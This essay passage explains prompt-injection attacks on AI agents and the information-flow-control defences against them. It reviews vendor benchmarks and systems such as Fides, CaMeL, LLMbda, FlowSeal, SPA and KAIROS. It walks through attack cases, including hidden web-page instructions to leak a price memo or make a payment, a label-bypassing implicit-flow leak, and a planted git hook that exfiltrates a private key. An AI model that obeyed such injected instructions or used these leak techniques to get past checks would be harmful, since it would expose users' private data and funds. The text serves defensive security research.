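Developers' figures for their latest models look much better than the results of these experiments. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's July results on a benchmark that allowed repeated attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded against Opus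 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

OpenAI uses a different test, in which a model called GPT-Red generates the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, where instructions are hidden in material such as e-mails and web pages. These percentages cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the attacks and tasks differ, and neither company's figures measure how often real deployments are breached.

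The test results also don't show how much role tags contribute. Developers test a model after all its training, and sometimes with extra filters, so a low failure rate may come more from recognising familiar attacks than from respecting the tag. That would explain why Opus 5 does so well on Anthropic's benchmark but still accepts forged user messages in the AgentDojo tests.

An attack that usually fails on the first attempt can still succeed if it is repeated. VentureBeat reported on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in February 2026 as an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If the attempts on the graphical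 interface had been independent, at least one of 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

The same arithmetic applies to a written label. Suppose an attacker can send OpenClaw five differently worded tasks, and the strong label reduces the chance that the model accepts each one to 28%. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%, which is close to the 84% for a single attempt with no label. Assuming independence is generous to the attacker, and five attempts might gain nothing against GLM-5.3, which refused every such task in Han's test. But an attacker can also rewrite a message after each failure, which the attacker in Han's test did not do.

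Attackers can spread their attempts over many targets instead. If an attack with a 0.2% success rate reaches 10,000 agents through public issues, it will hijack about 20 of them.

A tag that the model has to interpret therefore only lowers the probability of failure, and an adversary can work to raise it again. Such a tag is still useful for an agent that sorts issues and whose mistakes a maintainer can undo, because it takes only a few words and will defeat many careless attacks. An agent that can read private repositories and post in public also needs software outside the model that checks the labels and can block the action.

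## Labels enforced by software outside the model

A language model in an agent only proposes tool calls. The program around the model runs them, so it can check the labels first and block a call, as a guard blocks a transfer between two networks. The program compares labels without interpreting the text they're attached to, so a stranger's instructions in that text cannot override the check, however well they imitate the user.

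Such a program follows rules called information-flow control, which are decades older than agents. Every input gets a label, and data made from several inputs gets a label at least as strict as each input's label. Before data leaves or triggers an action, software compares its label with what the action requires.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built these rules into Fides, an agent at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). In one version, each label records whether the data is trusted and the set *S* of people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people in both sets may read it (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂). Whatever the model writes next gets the combined label of everything it has read (its context), because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.

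The software then applies one of two checks to a proposed tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the context and the call's arguments are trusted. A call that sends data to a set of recipients *R* may go ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*. The second check is the guard's country condition, applied to people instead of countries.

Suppose Ann and Bob buy equipment for a company. A memo that only they may read gives the highest price they will pay. Carol works for the supplier, which lists its prices on a public web page. Ann asks her agent to compare the page with the memo.

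1. Ann's request starts the context as trusted and readable by everyone.
2. The agent opens the memo, which is trusted. The context stays trusted, but only Ann and Bob may now read it.
3. The agent opens the web page, which everyone may read but which is untrusted. The context becomes untrusted, and its readers are still Ann and Bob.

Hidden instructions in the page tell the agent to mail the comparison to Carol and pay the supplier a deposit. If the model obeys, the software blocks the mail because Carol is not among the readers, and it blocks the payment because the context is untrusted. The agent can still mail the comparison to Bob.

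Now suppose that someone has labelled the memo public by mistake. The combined label after step 3 is untrusted and readable by everyone.

| Proposed call | Check | Memo labelled for Ann and Bob | Memo labelled public by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the comparison to Bob | Bob is among the readers | Sent | Sent |
| Mail the comparison to Carol | Carol is among the readers | Blocked | Sent |
| Pay the supplier a deposit | The context is trusted | Blocked | Blocked |

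The same check, working correctly, lets Carol see the highest price the company will pay. The mistake can happen without anyone choosing a label, because Fides treats the user's messages as trusted and public unless the operator sets another label. If Ann pastes the memo into her request, its text is labeled public.

Sometimes Ann will want Carol to have something from the memo. Declassification deliberately lowers a confidentiality label, and endorsement is its counterpart for integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that allows outgoing mail if its recipients may read the data or if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to send the mail. If Ann asks the agent to send Carol the memo and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the mail goes through, on the assumption that Ann intended it. A stranger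 cannot trigger this exception, but a model that misunderstands Ann can, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control does not protect against such errors.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

With these rules alone, an agent that has read one web page can take no consequential action for the rest of the task. Fides avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It adapts the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In Ann's task, it works as follows:

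1. The planner asks for the web page. The software fetches it, sees that its label is stricter than the context's, and stores the text under a variable name. The planner sees only the name.
2. The planner needs the price, so it passes the variable to a second, quarantined model with a question. That model reads the page but has no tools.
3. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, with the combined label of the context and everything that went into the answer.
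4. The planner asks to mail that variable to Bob. The software replaces the name with the stored text, checks the text's label against the recipient, and sends the mail.

The planner never read the page, so its context is still trusted and it can take consequential actions. Fides hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label stricter, so the planner still sees trusted fields, such as a date that the mail system generated.

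A malicious page can still deceive the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that makes the model produce an empty summary. Bob may therefore get a wrong price, but the page cannot control who receives the mail. An operator who needs a stronger guarantee can require the arguments to be trusted too, which would block this mail.

Some tasks require the planner to get information from untrusted text. If Ann asks the agent to add a meeting to her calendar when an e-mail requests one, the planner needs to determine whether there is a request. Fides can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow the planner to act on the answer, since a stranger can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. Each such acceptance is a small endorsement, but together they can let through much more information,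 since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark tests. The planner can also read a variable in full, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which separates the two models more strictly. A privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. For Ann, the program might fetch the page, have a quarantined model extract the price, compare it with the limit and mail Bob the result. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted recipients, and checks that record against the tool's policy before each call. The privileged model never sees the values, so it cannot change the program if the page turns out to list prices for a different product,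 whereas the Fides planner can read the page and accept the restrictions that follow.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. By their count, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and those 21 succeeded because the planner sometimes chose to read the hidden text. Adding the label checks reduced the count to zero. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but Costa and colleagues did not count kinds of success that their policy allows, such as attacks that change the wording of a message without redirecting it.

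The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with the same checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the software cannot distinguish from a prompt injection.

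AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants an attack. The result of zero shows that the checks worked on correctly labelled data, but the test did not measure how often a real mailbox or database would supply a wrong label.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a larger drop in the banking environment, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed.

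### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their planning loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, running the same sequence of steps on two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets produces the same public data.

The definition holds the agent's steps fixed, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose a tool accepts meeting invitations and sends no text, so the policy has no outgoing data to check. If the agent accepts Carol's invitation only when the memo allows a higher price, Carol learns something about the memo. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately, because closing it would bar the agent from nearly every publicly visible action once it had read a secret.

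The proof also assumes that the model is a deterministic function and that the user's messages, the configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It leaves out signals such as timing and message length. Most importantly, it covers how labels are enforced, not whether they are correct. If a tool wrongly labels the memo public, the memo still reaches Carol even though the theorem holds.

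CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found a way to leak data past its labels. An attacker wants to know whether an account balance is above some threshold. The program starts with two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, both true, and then does three things:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send the attacker an e-mail.

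If the balance is high, step 1 changes *tmp* and makes it secret. Step 2 then does nothing, so *rich* keeps its value and its public label, and the program sends the e-mail. If the balance is low, *tmp* stays true, step 2 sets *rich* to false, and the program sends no e-mail. The attacker learns whether the balance is high from a variable that the software still labels public. Computer scientists have known this trick since the 1970s. It is difficult for an attacker to get such a program written when the planner reads nothing untrusted, but an ordinary program could contain the same pattern by accident.

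Garby and colleagues also point out that the code around CaMeL's interpreter retries after a failure but doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model. If a step that depends on a secret would write to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run. They prove a stronger property than explicit secrecy, and a proof-checking program has checked the proof. If two runs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer sees the same results with the same probabilities, apart from differences due to runs that never finish. Those differences are bounded. For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret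 and 4% with another, the differences between the probabilities of all the visible results add up to at most 6 percentage points.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes at run time. Endorsing a value weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

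The proof still depends on somebody labelling the inputs. LLMbda treats a value without a label as trusted and public, so that programmers need to mark only the exceptions. If a programmer forgets to label the memo, the verified software will treat it as public, whereas a guard that refuses unlabelled data would block it.

### Contexts that become too strict

Combined labels only become stricter. If Ann's agent also opens a personnel file that only Ann and Dana may read, Ann becomes the context's only permitted reader, and the agent can no longer mail the comparison to Bob. If it then opened a fourth document that Ann may not read, nobody would be allowed to read the context. The developers of PRISM were reacting to the same problem in military systems.

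Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages that influenced the model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone, so that it can carry a looser label. Zhang (2026) rejects such shortcuts in *Agent libOS*, which describes a software layer that runs agents for long periods. The system keeps a label even when the model appears not to have used the labeled text. This rule is safer against hidden influence, but it makes agents ask people for exceptions more often.

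Another remedy is to give the planner the policies. Fides does not do this, so its planner may read an untrusted variable it does not need and then have its next call blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of Fides to prevent this. Prudentia states each tool's policy in the tool's description and shows the planner the label of its own context. Before reading a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

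One measure of these agents is how many AgentDojo tasks they complete without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding label checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent then needed approval only for calls that broke a policy. Fides reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. Labels therefore reduce how often people must give approval, as well as blocking attacks. Comparisons with undefended agents leave out this benefit.

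### Exceptions that people grant

When a policy blocks a call, the software can ask the user to approve the call. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the data. Suppose an e-mail from a colleague lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. Ann has to approve ten calls if the planner reads the e-mail as untrusted, but if she endorses the e-mail first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent does all ten jobs without asking again. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human decisions across the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for Fides, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

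Fewer requests should reduce confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. But an endorsement covers more than a single approval does. If the e-mail contains an eleventh job in a paragraph that Ann skimmed, her endorsement covers that job too, whereas a separate request to make a payment might have alerted her. The experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests a benign task would cause and assumed the person would approve them. They leave the design of the request screens to future work.

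Prudentia has no equivalent for confidentiality. Whether Carol may have a figure from the memo depends on which figure it is and why she needs it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore prefer that a person approve the particular message without changing the memo's label.

Agent libOS applies the same preference to everything that leaves the system. When sensitive data needs a person's permission to go to a particular destination, the person grants a release that covers one exact payload, one destination, one operation and the current versions of the source files. Each release works only once and expires at a deadline. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the data was sent, the software does not send it again under the same release. GitHub's approval tag, by contrast, appears to stay on an issue after the issue's author edits it.

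A release leaves the source's label unchanged, so a second message with the same content needs a new release. No release can make untrusted data acceptable for an action that requires trusted data. Lowering the label requires a separate right for that object, which the model's memory tools cannot request. Zhang does not claim a general theorem about information flow for the system, and his tests with real models consisted of only 42 runs.

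### Summaries, paraphrases and omissions

A summary of Ann's memo may share no sentence with it, so a filter that searches for the memo's wording would miss the summary. Information-flow control would catch it, because the label depends on what the model read, regardless of what it wrote. But once the agent has read the memo, even "Thanks, see you on Monday" gets the memo's label, and the software would block that message on its way to Carol.

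*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal. Each private record has a label, taken from existing information such as an e-mail's sender or a document's access list, that names its owner and permitted recipients. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read private records and the recipient is not on the owner's list of trusted people, the code sends the records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which must answer "safe" or "blocked". That model never sees the agent's conversation with the person asking, so it does not read their arguments for disclosure.

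Shim and colleagues designed the system after finding that models could be tricked without any hidden instructions. In one scenario, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health records, and his former wife, Emily, wants to see them. She creates a shared page that mixes true and invented entries about Mark, then asks the agent to tidy it by deleting those that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries that remain are the true ones. This attack and two similar ones obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items when the defence relied on the model to recognise requests for private information.

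With FlowSeal, the leak rate across all the attacks was between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best competing defence. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a private record reaches an outside party unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The proof thus confines the uncertainty to that model, a content checker with the usual misses and false alarms. It also assumes correctly registered records and honest tools, and does not cover prompt injection.

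The FlowSeal paper reports no test against Fides. It describes Fides as leaving enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues put the check in ordinary code. A fairer contrast is that Fides would block the harmless message to Carol, while FlowSeal's checker could clear it.

### Memory between sessions

If labels last only as long as a task, the comparison that the agent saves to a notes file has no labels when the agent reads it the next day. Software that then labels the notes as the user's own data will treat the supplier's text as trusted and the price limit as public.

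Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that stores the details of an invoice containing an attacker's bank account. The next day, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The stored account number can do harm without an accompanying instruction, because the user has ordered the payment.

SPA stores each result with its label. When the next request arrives, the planner sees a description of what is in storage, such as an invoice from a certain company, but neither the stored values nor their labels. It writes a complete plan, and the software checks every flow of data in the plan before running any of it. On Tuesday, the account number comes out of storage with its untrusted label, and the software rejects the plan to pay that account. The planner does not get a second attempt, because it or an attacker could learn from failed attempts how to get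 past the check.

Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to tasks that run over several requests. The checks reduced successful attacks to 0.2% on these tasks and to zero on the original ones. They also reduced the share of original tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need a value from outside, such as the supplier's account number when paying an invoice. SPA accounts for compromised tools, which Fides and CaMeL do not, but it trusts the labels and policies that the operator has configured for each tool.

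Agent libOS also keeps labels attached to stored objects, saved copies of a running agent and messages between agents, where an agent could otherwise lose them. If Ann's agent starts a second agent and passes it the memo, the memo keeps its label, so delegating the work does not remove the restriction.

### Actions that bypass the check

All these systems check calls to known tools, but many agents can also write and run programs. A script that opens a network connection may bypass the mail tool and its policy. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the check at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. Every action arrives there as a file operation or a network request, whatever caused it, and the agent needs no modification.

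The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. Kairos releases an action that the policy clearly allows. If the policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, Kairos can hold it while the agent continues on a provisional copy of the files. In one example, an agent sets up a code repository by following an untrusted guide, which includes a step to install a script that runs whenever a new version of the code is saved. Many honest guides include the same step, so Kairos holds the change instead of rejecting it. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out the programmer's private key. Kairos blocks the request because the policy forbids it, and the reviewer, by default a language model, can use the attempt as evidence to discard the script.

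On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. A strict version that refused every action the policy could not decide completed only 42.7%, and any additional attacks it stopped were within normal variation between runs. In these tests, holding an action until more was known recovered most of the tasks lost under strict labels.

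Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the machine without passing the monitor, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. They do not guarantee that the monitor decides correctly. The monitor is outside the agent and cannot follow a secret that the agent has deliberately encoded, so they assume the agent doesn't disguise data. The reviewing model can also be deceived.

Software can fail to enforce a label, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's e-mails and documents. Companies can label an e-mail confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. In February 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported on a Microsoft service notice about a fault first detected in January. Copilot's chat had been summarising e-mails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite such policies.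 Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began rolling out a fix.

The software failed to apply the restriction to two folders. Nobody had attacked the system, and the reports did not suggest that the labels were wrong. Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, which is plausible because the e-mails were the users' own. But the companies had set the policy to keep that text out of the assistant. If a user had pasted the assistant's summary of one of these e-mails into an unlabelled document, later checks would have had no label to act on.
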